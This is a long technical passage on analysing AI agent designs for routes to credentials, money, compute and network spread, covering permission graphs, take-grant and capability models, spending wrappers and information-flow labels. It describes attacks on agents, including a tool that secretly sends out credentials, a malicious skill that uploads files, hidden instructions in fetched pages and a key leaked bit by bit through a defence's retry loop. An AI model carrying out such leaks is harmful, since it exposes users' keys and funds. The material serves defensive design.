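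An analyst checking this design should instead give the file reader the label of the most sensitive file it could open. This would cause many false alarms in a folder that contains a key, but most would disappear if the engineer moved the key elsewhere.

The analyser also has trouble with loops. If two components each read something the other writes, neither can come first, so by default the analyser leaves both out of the ordering. Santra and colleagues found no loops in their 43 agents, but two agents that take turns editing the same notes would form one.

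Some code is outside the analyser's scope, including code that modifies itself after deployment, deliberately obscured code, and remote services whose source is unavailable. A sound check can still include these as nodes, but it has to assume that they use every permission they hold and pass on all the data they receive.

### Tool descriptions and tool servers

Nothing makes a tool's description match its code, so a graph built from descriptions can be wrong, though it would be much easier to build because every tool has a short description. Santra and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that also reads a credentials file and sends its contents out with each request. The model is given only the description, so it can't detect this. They cite studies that found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases. These need not be malicious, because a developer can change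 a tool and forget to update its description.

Accurate tool descriptions wouldn't solve the problem either. `sync_prefs` synchronises the user's preferences, as described. The leak comes from what another tool has put in the same dictionary, and a description of `sync_prefs` alone couldn't be expected to cover that.

Anyone who reads the code instead must first find out which code belongs to which tool. Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examined 200 server projects and found that only 84 attached each tool's name directly to the function that does the work. Others used a general handler that receives every request and picks a function by the tool's name.

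One server in the paper offers a tool called `fetch_html`. One part of the code lists the tool's name, and a handler elsewhere checks each requested name against `fetch_html` and passes matching requests to a function that downloads a page. An analyser has to connect the list, the handler and the function before it can draw the tool's edges. It then has to trace the address from the model to a network request, and the page, which may contain hidden instructions, back to the model.

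The researchers' analyser found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers. They also ran it on 15,452 public servers and manually confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 of them. They assumed honest developers and looked for mistakes, so their results are weaker evidence about tools whose developers are hiding something.

### Written instructions

Agents can also load "skills", which are folders of written instructions and often scripts. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a malicious skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Its instructions tell the agent to run a backup script on each finished presentation, and the script uploads the file to an outside server. The instructions look like ordinary office procedure, and many legitimate scripts upload files.

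The method in that paper uses a language model to translate each instruction into operations from a fixed list, such as reading a file or sending data to a server. An instruction to read a private key and upload it becomes two operations, and the output of the first is the input to the second. A program then joins these operations to a graph of the scripts, so a path can begin in the instructions and end in the code.

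The translation was correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 instructions from real skills, depending on the language model. But skills can have many steps. If each step had a 94% chance of being translated correctly and errors were independent, a skill with 20 steps would have only a 29% chance of containing no errors. Errors in harmless steps wouldn't matter, but others could remove an edge from the graph.

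The translation is useful for finding malicious skills, and the researchers confirmed 627 among 66,157 on a public marketplace. A reachability check can rely on a safer assumption it already makes, that the model may call any of its tools with any arguments. Written instructions can't add to what the model might do with those tools, but any script the agent can run is a new component with its own edges. In the PowerPoint example, the script would give an agent that previously had no network tool a way to send files to an outside server, and the graph should include that edge however harmless the instructions look.

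### Edges that come from settings

A complete graph of the source code can lack the most important edges, because administrators grant many permissions outside the code. In a cloud service, for example, an administrator can attach a role to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine can then request temporary keys with that role's permissions from a fixed internal address, even if their source code contains no key and doesn't mention the role.

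If the programming agent's page fetcher runs on such a machine, the model may be able to fetch the keys as if they were a web page. Santra and colleagues found a weakness in real agents that could let a user-supplied address lead to this kind of internal service. On Amazon's cloud, a newer version of the service requires a preliminary request that a simple page fetcher can't send, but older machines may still accept requests without it. Whether the edge exists therefore depends on a machine setting as well as the tool's code.

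To add edges for held permissions, the analyst finds the role each component runs under and reads the policy attached to it. Every operation the policy allows on a target resource becomes an edge. Policies often use wildcards, so a single line can grant permission to read every stored secret in an account. If the policy allows the component to create a machine and attach a different role to it, the graph also needs an edge to that role.

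Leaving a setting out can also grant permissions. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source projects that run containers on Kubernetes, a system for managing them, and found that 112 did not specify Linux privileges. Those containers get a default set from the software that runs them, not from Kubernetes, so the same settings file could produce different edges on two systems. In one of the ten projects they analysed in detail, a single line that turned on privileged mode gave the container 41 privileges, of which it did not need 35, according to their tool. The analyst should therefore extract permissions from the settings of the system that will run the design, after filling in any templates and defaults.

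Automated build systems add edges between seemingly unrelated components. Whenever someone changes the code, a service such as GitHub Actions can run the project's tests on a separate machine, often with network access and sometimes with keys for publishing the finished software. An agent that can change the code may therefore be able to run commands on that machine. Forbidding it to edit the build settings doesn't prevent this, because it could put the commands in a test that the build runs. The graph needs a write edge from the agent to the repository, an edge from the repository to the build machine, and edges from the build machine to the network and to every key the build receives.

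## Working out how far permissions can spread

The finished graph shows which permissions each component holds when the system starts, but some permissions let a component acquire others. An agent that is allowed to assign roles can give itself a more powerful one, and a service that holds references to other services can pass those references to its callers. The analyst therefore needs to know which permissions each component could hold after any sequence of operations the platform allows.

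### A question with no general algorithm

In 1976 Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved, in *Protection in Operating Systems*, that no algorithm can determine, for every access-control system, whether a given permission can spread. They represent a system as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that can act), a column for each thing a subject might use, including other subjects, and a list of permissions in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain permissions are present, then adds or deletes permissions, rows or columns. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else permission to read it. A permission can spread if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell that lacked it.

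Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order. The symbol on a square is a permission its subject holds over itself. The subject under the head also holds a permission representing the machine's current state.

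Each instruction of the machine then becomes a command. For example, the instruction "in state 3, on reading A, write B, move right and enter state 5" becomes a command that checks whether a subject holds permissions 3 and A over itself and owns the next subject. If so, the command replaces 3 and A with B and gives the next subject permission 5. Another command creates a new subject when the head reaches the end of the tape. The permission that stands for the halting state appears in the table if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can always predict the spread of permissions, because it could then also predict whether any machine halts, which is impossible.

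The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from the rules for changing permissions and the power to create new subjects, not from any program's code. Without creation, the table would have a fixed size and finitely many possible contents, so a program could in principle try them all. That wouldn't help much in practice, since a 10-by-10 table with four possible permissions in each cell has 2^400 possible contents.

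The result shows only that some sets of rules make the question undecidable. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often misread it as showing that the question is never decidable, and they cite three protection systems for which researchers have proved it decidable. An analyst whose platform has complicated rules can model them with simpler ones that allow at least as much. For example, if the platform lets administrators share a permission only during office hours, the model can let them share it at any time.

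### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder developed the take-grant model in 1976 to find rules under which the question has an answer. It uses a graph whose nodes are either subjects, which can act, or objects, which cannot. An edge from *x* to *y* carries the permissions that *x* has over *y*. Two of these, take and grant, control how other permissions move. The model has four rules, and in each of them *x* must be a subject:

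| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | *x* has take over *y*, and *y* has a permission over *z* | *x* gets that permission over *z* |
| Grant | *x* has grant over *y*, and *x* has a permission over *z* | *y* gets that permission over *z* |
| Create | None | *x* makes a new node and has any permissions it likes over it |
| Remove | *x* has permissions over *y* | *x* gives up some or all of them |

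An object can hold permissions it can't use. A shared folder of references is one example. A component with the grant permission over the folder can put a reference in, and one with the take permission can get it out. An analyst looking for the worst case can ignore the remove rule. *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) points out that none of the rules requires a permission to be absent, so giving one up never makes anything else possible.

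### Why direction stops mattering

An agent that can grant permissions to another agent can also get permissions back from it, even though take and grant each look one-way. Suppose a planning agent has grant over a worker agent, and the worker has permission to use a database but the planner doesn't. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, shows how the planner can get that permission from the worker.

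1. The planner creates a new node, with take and grant over it.
2. The planner grants the worker its grant permission over the new node.
3. The worker grants the new node its permission to use the database.
4. The planner takes that permission from the new node.

The new node acts as a drop box, and the same method can pass permissions backwards along a take edge. If the planner has take over the worker, it can take the worker's permissions directly. To pass permissions the other way, the worker creates a drop box, the planner takes the grant permission over it from the worker and uses that to put its own permissions there, and the worker then collects them. So when two subjects cooperate, permissions can flow both ways between them, whether the edge is take or grant and whichever way it points.

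A reachability check assumes that all untrusted components cooperate. If a planner can send references to 20 workers and one of them can make payments, the model therefore treats all 21 agents as able to make payments. The result is the same even if an engineer made the channels one-way to keep the workers apart.

The direction of an edge still matters when one end is an object. A folder is passive and can't create a drop box or grant anything, so a component that has only the grant right over the folder can't get references out of it.

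### The condition for sharing

Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the exact condition under which a node can acquire a permission. It uses four terms:

- An **island** is a largest possible group of subjects joined to one another by take or grant edges, in any direction. Any member can obtain whatever another member holds.
- A **bridge** joins two subjects through objects. It may consist of take edges that all point the same way. Otherwise, it has one grant edge, pointing either way, and any take edges on each side of it point away from the subject at that end.
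- A **terminal span** is a chain of take edges leading from a subject to another node. The subject can use it to collect permissions from that node.
- An **initial span** is a chain of take edges followed by one grant edge, all pointing away from a subject. The subject can use it to deliver permissions to the last node.

If *x* doesn't already have a certain permission over *y*, it can get it exactly when all of these hold:

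1. Some node *s* has that permission over *y*.
2. Some subject *s′* can collect from *s*, either because *s′* is *s* or because a terminal span leads from *s′* to *s*.
3. Some subject *x′* can deliver to *x*, either because *x′* is *x* or because an initial span leads from *x′* to *x*.
4. *s′* and *x′* are in the same island, or in islands joined by a chain of bridges.

These conditions are enough because *s′* collects the permission, the subjects along the chain pass it on, and *x′* delivers it. Bishop's proof that they are also necessary starts from the fact that no rule can give anyone a permission over an existing node unless some node already has that permission over it. The permission therefore has to move along take and grant edges.

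The conditions mention only the original graph, even though subjects can create any number of nodes. A created node is connected to the original graph only through its creator, so it can help carry permissions along an existing connection but can't join parts of the graph that weren't already connected. Creation therefore doesn't make the question undecidable here, although it does in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's general model.

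The conditions also make the check fast, with a running time proportional to the size of the graph. A program can find the islands in one pass and follow bridges and spans with a search that tracks only the current node and how much of the required pattern it has matched. Because the pattern has a fixed number of stages, the search examines each edge a fixed number of times.

Frank and Bishop instead compute everything that every node could ever obtain, including information. They show that each subject needs to create only one node, so the graph at most doubles in size. But their method takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of nodes, which could mean around a trillion steps for 1,000 nodes. Checking separately whether each of the 1,000 nodes can reach each of four target resources would take 4,000 fast searches, or roughly 40 million steps if the graph has 10,000 edges.

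### A worked graph

An example system has three subjects (a planner, a worker and a deployer) and three objects (a shared folder, a vault of references and a cloud account). The permission `start` lets its holder start machines in the account.

```
planner --grant--> worker --take--> folder <--grant-- deployer

|

take

|

v
                              cloud account <--start-- vault
```

The planner could eventually start a machine, because all the conditions are met, even though at the outset no subject has `start` and the planner can only give references to the worker. The vault has `start` over the account, and the deployer can collect from the vault. The planner and the worker form one island, and the deployer forms another. The folder is a bridge between them because the worker has a take edge to it and the deployer has a grant edge to it. The planner is a subject, so it needs no other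 subject to deliver the permission.

The full sequence takes seven steps:

| Step | Action | Who has `start` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deployer takes `start` from the vault | Vault, deployer |
| 2 | The deployer grants `start` to the folder | The same, plus the folder |
| 3 | The worker takes `start` from the folder | The same, plus the worker |
| 4 | The planner creates a drop box, with take and grant over it | No change |
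| 5 | The planner grants the worker its grant permission over the drop box | No change |
| 6 | The worker grants `start` to the drop box | The same, plus the drop box |
| 7 | The planner takes `start` from the drop box | The same, plus the planner |

Snyder also shows how to compute, for any graph, the minimum number of subjects that must take part in such a transfer. In this example the minimum is three, because the planner, worker and deployer all have to act. If an engineer could guarantee that one of them would never cooperate, that would block the transfer.

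The guarantee must also cover the take permission that the deployer's code holds over the vault. Even if the code never grants `start` to anything, it could grant that take permission to the folder. The permission would then reach the planner by the same route, and the planner could take `start` directly from the vault.

Snyder's theorem about theft shows when a promise not to grant a permission is enough. It assumes that the nodes that start with the permission never grant it, while everyone cooperates in every other way. A thief can then succeed only by gaining the take permission over one of those original holders. If the engineer removed the vault and gave `start` straight to the deployer, the deployer's promise never to grant it would be enough, because nobody has or could obtain the take permission over the deployer.

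The simpler repair is to remove an edge. The edges in this graph form a single chain, so removing any one of them would keep `start` from the planner. But if the deployer needs the folder to leave reports for the worker, the engineer could keep it and replace the grant permission with write permission and the take permission with read permission. The deployer and worker could then exchange text but not references.

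### Transferring permissions and transferring information

In 1979 Bishop and Snyder extended the take-grant model with rules for transfers of information. They called these transfers *de facto* and transfers of permissions *de jure*. Miller and Shapiro adapted this distinction to separate permission from authority.

Bishop lists four situations in which *x* can learn what *z* knows or contains:

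- *z* writes to something that *x* reads
- *x* reads from *y*, which reads from *z*
- *y* reads from *z* and writes to *x*
- *z* writes to *y*, which writes to *x*.

Whenever one of these applies, the analyst adds a dashed edge to the graph to show that *x* can in effect read *z*. Dashed edges can combine with other read and write edges to produce more dashed edges, but no subject can take or grant them, because they don't represent permissions. Bishop assumes that any information that could have moved has moved, so the result is an over-approximation.

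In the repaired design, `start` can no longer pass from the deployer to the worker. But if the deployer can read the vault, it can copy the contents into a report. The worker can then read the report and copy it into a file that the planner created and shared with it. The permissions check passes, but the information check shows that the planner can learn the vault's contents. This is harmless if the vault holds a reference that works only for its holder, but if it holds a cloud key written as text, the planner can use the key to start machines.

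Bishop proves that a program can also determine in linear time whether information can reach a given party. He treats capabilities as a special form of information that can travel along fewer paths than ordinary data. A platform that keeps capabilities separate from text therefore leaves the analyst far fewer paths to check.

### How references spread in a capability system

In the object-capability model, which Miller and Shapiro describe, a component can affect another only by sending a message through a reference, and messages can carry further references. A component can get a reference in just four ways:

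1. **Initial conditions.** It holds the reference when the system starts.
2. **Creation.** It creates a component and receives the only reference to it.
3. **Endowment.** Its creator gives it references at the moment of creation.
4. **Introduction.** Another component sends it the reference in a message.

Under these rules, two parts of the graph that start with no references between them can never become connected. A new component belongs to its creator's part, because only its creator has a reference to it. The creator can endow it only with references the creator already holds, which all lead to the same part. For an introduction, the sender needs references to both the recipient and the component it is introducing, so all three must already be in the same part. No single step can therefore create the first reference between the two parts, and by induction no sequence of steps can.

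The argument holds only if components have no other way to obtain references or influence one another. Miller and Shapiro exclude C++ because programs can turn numbers into references, and Smalltalk and Java because their shared global variables let components communicate without holding references to each other. Some languages' type systems rule out such loopholes.

The internet can also connect two components that have no direct link, so the analyst should add a node for the outside world and connect it to every component that can send or receive network traffic.

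This analysis is of little use for parts that do have a path between them. A component can return references to its caller as well as receive them, so direction again stops mattering when both sides cooperate. In most useful programs the main routine creates or holds everything else, so the whole program is connected, and a graph search alone finds that anything might reach anything.

### Taking behaviour into account

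The remedy is to use what the analyst knows about some of the components. Suppose an agent needs to spend up to $50 from an account that holds $100,000. The engineer gives the agent a reference to a purse, a small trusted component that holds the reference to the account and pays out at most $50 in total. Replacing a broad capability with a wrapper that permits less is called attenuation.

```
agent ----> purse ----> account ($100,000)
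```

Miller and Shapiro separate bounds that use only the arrangement of permissions from tighter ones that also use the behaviour of some components. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, propose formal definitions of permission and authority, with bounds that are current or eventual, and topological (from the graph alone) or behavioural. For the purse, the bounds come out as follows:

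| What the agent has | From the graph alone | Using the purse's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Current permission | Call the purse | Call the purse |
| Eventual permission | Call the purse and the account | Call the purse |
| Eventual authority | Spend $100,000 | Spend $50 |

The graph alone gives a bound of $100,000 because nothing in it prevents the purse from giving the agent the account or making any payment the agent requests. That bound is sound, but it would be the same if the engineer had given the agent the account itself. Miller and Shapiro blame 30 years of such analysis for mistaken proofs that capability systems cannot enforce certain policies. The analysis treated all programs as hostile, including those meant to enforce security.

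### What must be true of the purse

The $50 figure is only as good as the proof that the purse keeps to it. A simple version might look like this:

```
def make_purse(account):
    remaining = 50

    def pay(amount, payee):
        nonlocal remaining
        if not (0 < amount <= remaining):
            return False
        remaining = remaining - amount
        account.transfer(amount, payee)
        return True

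    return pay
```

The engineer must first show that the reference to the account never leaves the purse. `pay` returns only `True` or `False`, but an error message from `transfer` might include details of the account object. Because the example is in Python, code that holds `pay` can also inspect the function's stored variables and pull out the account, so this purse would protect nothing if the agent's code ran in the same process. The agent must also have no other route to the account and no way to get a second purse. If it could call a service that makes purses on request, it could spend another $50 with each new purse.

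Repeated calls require an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every call keeps true. Here it is:

total paid + `remaining` ≤ 50, and `remaining` ≥ 0

Initially, the purse has paid nothing and `remaining` is 50. A refused call changes neither amount. An accepted call subtracts a positive amount from `remaining` and adds at most that amount to the total paid, provided that `transfer` never moves more money than the amount passed to `pay`. The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls, and the total never exceeds $50. If a transfer fails after the subtraction, the agent loses part of its allowance, but the limit still holds.

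Small changes to the code can break this argument. Without the test that the amount is positive, a payment of −$1,000 would raise `remaining` to $1,050. A less obvious mistake is to write the test as "refuse if `amount <= 0` or `amount > remaining`". The special value "not a number" makes both comparisons false, so the purse would accept it. `remaining` would then become "not a number", and the purse would accept every later payment, however large. The invariant also fails if `remaining` resets to 50 when the purse's process restarts.

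The invariant is still not enough if two calls can run at once. Suppose the agent sends two requests for $30 at the same moment:

| Order | First call | Second call | `remaining` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that 30 ≤ 50 | | 50 |
| 2 | | Checks that 30 ≤ 50 | 50 |
| 3 | Subtracts 30 and pays | | 20 |
| 4 | | Subtracts 30 and pays | −10 |

The agent has spent $60. With 100 simultaneous requests for $50, it could spend $5,000. The engineer has to show that no other call can run between the check and the subtraction, for example because the purse holds a lock. Miller and Shapiro leave concurrency out of their model because capability systems handle it differently, so this part of the proof has to rely on how the particular platform handles it.

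The order of the last two operations matters even without simultaneous calls. If the purse paid before subtracting, and the payment ran code the agent controlled, that code could call `pay` again while `remaining` was still 50.

### Computing bounds when some components are trusted

An engineer can check one purse by hand, but a system may have dozens of trusted components among many untrusted ones. In *SCOLL*, Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005) describe a language for calculating what such a mixture allows. They argue that take-grant can't do this because it treats passing a permission on as a right. In a capability system, one component has to send the reference and another has to accept it, so a trusted component can stop a transfer by refusing to send or accept the reference.

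The analyst writes rules for what each component might do, given what it has so far. An untrusted component might do anything, so its rules let it call everything it can, send everything it has and accept everything it receives. The purse's rules let it call the account but never return a reference. A program then applies the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. In the example, the agent could send the purse every reference it has, but no rule gives the agent a reference to the account. The result is a reliable upper limit on how far permissions can spread, as long as the rules include everything the real components might do.

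The "caretaker" is a more complicated example. Three components, Alice, Bob and Carol, are involved. Alice gives Bob temporary access to Carol through a caretaker, which forwards his requests to Carol until Alice tells it to stop. Even a caretaker that works perfectly may fail to protect Carol. If Carol ever answers a request with a reference to herself, the caretaker will pass that reference to Bob, who can then keep using her after Alice revokes his access. A proof that examined only the caretaker would miss this problem.

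Spiessens (2007), in *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, developed the method further and built a tool called SCOLLAR. It checks whether a design meets a safety requirement and, if it doesn't, lists different ways to make it safe by restricting the trusted components while still letting them do their jobs. The analyst can start with crude rules and refine them only where they fail. Spiessens reports that Miller prefers such bounds because a program can compute them in reasonable time and they tighten as the analyst describes behaviour in more detail.

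Letting one node stand for a group, such as a component and everything it ever creates, keeps the calculation finite. That node may do anything that any member may do, and Spiessens proves that the result is still a sound upper bound on how far permissions can spread.

Jaradin and colleagues' method assumes that knowledge and behaviour only grow, and it doesn't model time. Their calculation could therefore show that the purse never passes on its access to the account, but not that payments stop at $50. The engineer needs a proof about the code to establish that limit.

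### Proving what a wrapper allows

Such a proof has to cover every program that might use the wrapper. Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens provide a method in *Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*. Their simplest example with a wrapper uses a language in which programs can print only through a capability called `out`. The wrapper converts text to upper case and prints it with `out`. They want to prove that any program that has the wrapper, but not `out` itself, can print only upper-case text.

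They begin by choosing which effects are acceptable, in this case printing upper-case text. The choice must satisfy three conditions:

1. Doing nothing is acceptable.
2. Doing one acceptable thing after another is acceptable.
3. Using any of the basic capabilities that the program is allowed to hold directly is acceptable.

Their main theorem is that if everything a program receives has only acceptable effects when used, the program as a whole has only acceptable effects. The engineer therefore has to check only the wrapper, however long the untrusted program is and whatever it does within the language. The theorem would not apply if programs could write `out` in their code, because they would then have ambient authority to print anything.

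One technical obstacle is that programs can pass functions to one another. A function is acceptable if it behaves acceptably when given acceptable arguments, but those arguments may themselves be functions, so the definition is circular. Devriese and colleagues avoid this circularity by counting steps of computation. For example, whether a function is acceptable for ten steps depends only on which arguments are acceptable for nine steps or fewer.

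The second condition seems to rule out spending limits, since two payments of $30 are each below $50 but together exceed it. Devriese and colleagues show how to handle such rules by making them refer to the program's memory. To allow only one output, for example, they use a variable that starts at 0. Output is acceptable only while the variable is 0, and the program must set it to 1 afterwards. The same approach works for the purse, with `remaining` as the variable. Their full method specifies which states each shared piece of memory may pass through and which changes a given component may make. For the purse, the states would be the amounts left, and the agent could cause only decreases.

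They apply the full method to a web page that contains an untrusted advertisement. The page sets one of its own properties to 42, gives the advertisement a wrapper around the part of the page assigned to it, and then checks the property. The wrapper tracks how far down the page's structure the advertisement has moved and stops it from moving above its own part. They prove that if the procedure finishes, the property is still 42, assuming that the page's own objects behave normally and the advertisement starts with no other capabilities. An analysis of the graph alone could not show this, because a chain of references leads from the wrapper to the rest of the page.

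The method is demanding, and Murray observed in *Analysing Object-Capability Security* that researchers had done little adequate formal analysis even of the standard capability patterns. Devriese and colleagues also work with a reduced version of JavaScript that has no exceptions and runs one operation at a time. A proof about the purse in that language would miss both an error message containing the account and the two simultaneous payments of $30. The engineer can deal with both by making the real purse more like the model, using fixed text for every error and taking requests from a queue one at a time.

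## Tracking data and credentials that leak

Anyone who reads a cloud key can use it, so a data path to a key is also a path to the key's permissions. An analysis that covers only permissions misses such paths, as it did in the repaired design with the planner and the deployer.

A leaked key can open up more data, which may contain more keys, so a single search for leaks isn't enough. For example, an agent might be able to read a log file in which a script printed a storage key by mistake. The storage contains a server backup, and the backup contains a cloud key that the agent could use to create machines.

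```
log file --> storage key --> backup --> cloud key --> new machines
```

The agent starts without permission to read the backup, so a search for data leaks stops after finding the storage key, and a search for permissions finds nothing. The analyst has to alternate between the two searches. Denning concluded in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that a practical system needs both access control and flow control, because a right to read information is different from a right to pass it on.

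### Spreading permissions and data together

The joint procedure gives each secret its own label. A node's labels are the secrets it might contain or know.

```
repeat
    apply every rule by which a component could gain a permission

    for each x and y where data could now pass from x to y:
        add all of x's labels to y

    for each untrusted component c and each secret k in c's labels:
        give c every permission that k confers
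until a whole round adds nothing
```

In the example, the first round gives the agent the storage key and permission to read the storage. The second round gives it the cloud key and permission to create machines. The third round adds nothing unless a new machine comes with its own permissions. The design fails because creating machines is on the list of target resources.

The last step applies only to untrusted components because a trusted one uses a key only as its code specifies. The outside world counts as untrusted, so if a key can leak to the internet, the procedure treats the outside world as having all the access the key grants, even if the agent never uses the key.

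On a finite graph the procedure must stop, because it only adds secrets and permissions to nodes and never removes them. With *n* nodes, *s* secrets and *p* possible permissions, it can make at most *n*(*s* + *p*) additions. A graph with 100 nodes, 20 secrets and 50 permissions allows at most 7,000, which a computer can handle in moments. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling information flow while an agent runs, relies on a similar argument. Its labels come from a finite set and move in only one direction, so they can change only finitely many times.

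The order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, as long as no rule requires a permission or label to be absent. But the procedure can't represent revocation, so it treats a key that expires after an hour as permanent. This is the cautious choice, since an hour is long enough to create a machine or a longer-lasting key.

If components can create other components without limit, *n* has no upper bound and the argument fails. The analyst then needs a finite stand-in, such as one node for all the sub-agents that an agent might create, as in Spiessens's method. A single label should likewise cover all the keys that a particular service could issue. Merging nodes can cause false alarms. If one sub-agent handles payments and another browses the web, the merged node does both, so the check reports that the payment key can leak even if the two never communicate. Giving each role its own node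 prevents this, as long as the number of roles is fixed in advance.

### How labels combine

Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class, and specifies which classes information may flow between. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, the model must also allow it to flow from A to C, since a program could copy it to B and then to C.

Any two classes also have a join, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. The result of a calculation gets the join of its inputs' classes, so a program may store the result only where that join may flow. Denning's justification is that a program allowed to store *a* + *b* somewhere, but not *a* alone, could set *b* to zero and store *a* anyway.

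A finite set of classes with these properties and a lowest class forms a structure that mathematicians call a lattice. The simplest useful lattice has two classes, public and secret. The joint procedure uses sets of secrets instead, and the join of two sets is their union. With two keys, there are four classes, and information may flow only upwards:

```
        {cloud key, payment key}
           /                \
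     {cloud key}      {payment key}
           \                /
                  { }
```

Sets let the analyst forbid a combination without forbidding its parts. In Denning's example, a database can have one rule for names, another for salaries and a stricter one for names matched with salaries. *AgentCap* (2026) applies a cruder version of this idea to agents. Before deployment, it works out which permissions an agent could hold at the same time and flags any combination that includes both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It doesn't check whether the data could reach the channel, so it may flag harmless designs that a search for data paths would pass.

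### Leaks through a branch

A program can copy a secret without ever assigning it to anything. Denning gives an example by the computer scientist Fenton, which looks like this in Python:

```
copied = changed = False
if not secret: changed = True
if not changed: copied = True
```

Whether `secret` is true or false, `copied` ends up with the same value as `secret`. Denning calls this an implicit flow, because the information passes through the choice of which lines run.

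Fenton's idea for catching such flows was to put a label on the program counter, which records where the program has got to. While the program is inside a branch that depends on a secret, everything it assigns becomes secret too. This isn't enough if labels can change during the run:

| `secret` | Line 2 | Line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Doesn't assign; `changed` stays false and public | Assigns; the test used only public data | `copied` is true and public |
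| False | Assigns; `changed` becomes true and secret | Doesn't assign | `copied` is false and public |

In both cases the program has made a public copy of the secret. The monitor raises a label only when an assignment runs, and here the information leaks through an assignment that doesn't run. Denning's remedy is to examine the code beforehand, find everything that either branch could change, and raise the labels on all of it whichever branch runs. A check before deployment can do this for all the code in the design, but not for code that a model will write later.

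The flaw is easy to reintroduce. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports it in CaMeL, a well-known defence in which one model writes a program for the task and a separate model, with no tools, reads untrusted data. The paper also reports that CaMeL did not track information through the loop that retries failed programs. Each time the security policy blocked a program, the block could reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop allowed another attempt, so leaking a 256-bit key would take 256 attempts. Denning warned in 1976 that a program could deliberately cause violations so that its owner could read the secret from a record of the aborted operations.

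### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives the standard definition of what tracking labels is supposed to achieve. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. More exactly, if all the first group's commands are deleted from any sequence of commands, running the rest must give every member of the second group the same output as the full sequence would.

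For example, if Alice's commands don't interfere with Bob, then when he tries to open a file she has created, he must still get the message that no such file exists. Refusing him access would reveal that she had created it.

The corresponding test for a key is to replace it with a different one and check whether an outside observer can see any change. The definition covers every possible sequence of commands. Labels offer an easy way to prove that it holds, but they can raise false alarms. For example, if a program multiplies a key by zero, the result is labelled secret even though it is always zero. Goguen and Meseguer complained that analyses which chain together potential flows produce many cases that cannot occur.

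Strict noninterference is also too strong a requirement for a key that is in use. A cloud service accepts the right key and rejects a wrong one, so the outcome depends on the key. Any useful design needs exceptions, and each exception weakens the guarantee.

### Keys going out and instructions coming in

Labels can track both the confidentiality and the integrity of data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) frames confidentiality as the question "who may observe this data?" and integrity as the question "what sources influenced this data?"

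Confidentiality and integrity levels combine in opposite directions. *SPA* (2026), another design for controlling agents, gives mixed data the more restrictive of the two confidentiality levels but the lower of the two trust levels, so secret and public data combine to give a secret result, and trusted and untrusted data give an untrusted one. Santra and colleagues therefore needed separate tracks for leaks and injections.

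Both matter for every target resource, but not equally:

| Target resource | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Main concern: can the model or an outsider read a key? | Can outside text cause the system to issue a key or reset a password? |
| Money | Can a payment key leak? | Main concern: can outside text decide the payee or the amount? |
| Compute | Can a cloud key leak? | Main concern: can outside text decide what runs, or on how many machines? |
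| Network spread | Can a login key leak, or a copy of the agent's own files? | Can outside text choose the host to connect to or the program to start there? |

A reachability check already treats everything the model writes as untrusted, so whether the model has read a malicious web page doesn't affect integrity. Integrity depends on whether a trusted source determines the dangerous choice without going through the model. For example, if an agent pays invoices, the payee could come from a list that a person approved, while the model chooses only which invoice to pay next.

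### What a language model does to labels

In ordinary code, an analyser can trace which inputs each output depends on. A language model reads its whole context as a single stream of text, and nobody can tell which part produced a given word. The cautious rule is therefore to give every output the join of the labels on everything the model has read. *SPA* applies this rule even to a model that has no tools, so that an attacker's text can't come out of the model labelled as trusted.

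If the programming agent reads the settings file in its first minute, everything it writes afterwards has the cloud key's label. A check that forbids sending the key out must then block the agent from fetching any web page, including the documentation it was about to look up. Sessions therefore become more restricted the longer they run. If each tool call had an independent 10% chance of returning something secret, there would be an 88% chance that the model's context had a secret label after 20 calls. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state "label explosion", in which every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

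Dividing the work among several agents helps only a little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated agents that remember everything they receive and can never lower a sensitivity label. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. They compared several arrangements of five agents with an ideal one, in which agents that needed each other's results could always communicate directly. With four sensitive calls, routing every message through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. An agent that relays a secret acquires its label and passes that label on with later messages.

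Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving the sensitive tools to particular agents. But 20 agents that can all communicate directly have 190 connections to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents. Even the ideal arrangement couldn't prevent labels from spreading. The simulation used no language model and counted labels rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much work a real system would lose.

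Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the other labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels for an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but missed flows in 3.9% of episodes. The method might suit a run-time filter backed by other defences, but a sound check can't use it because a missed flow could carry the key.

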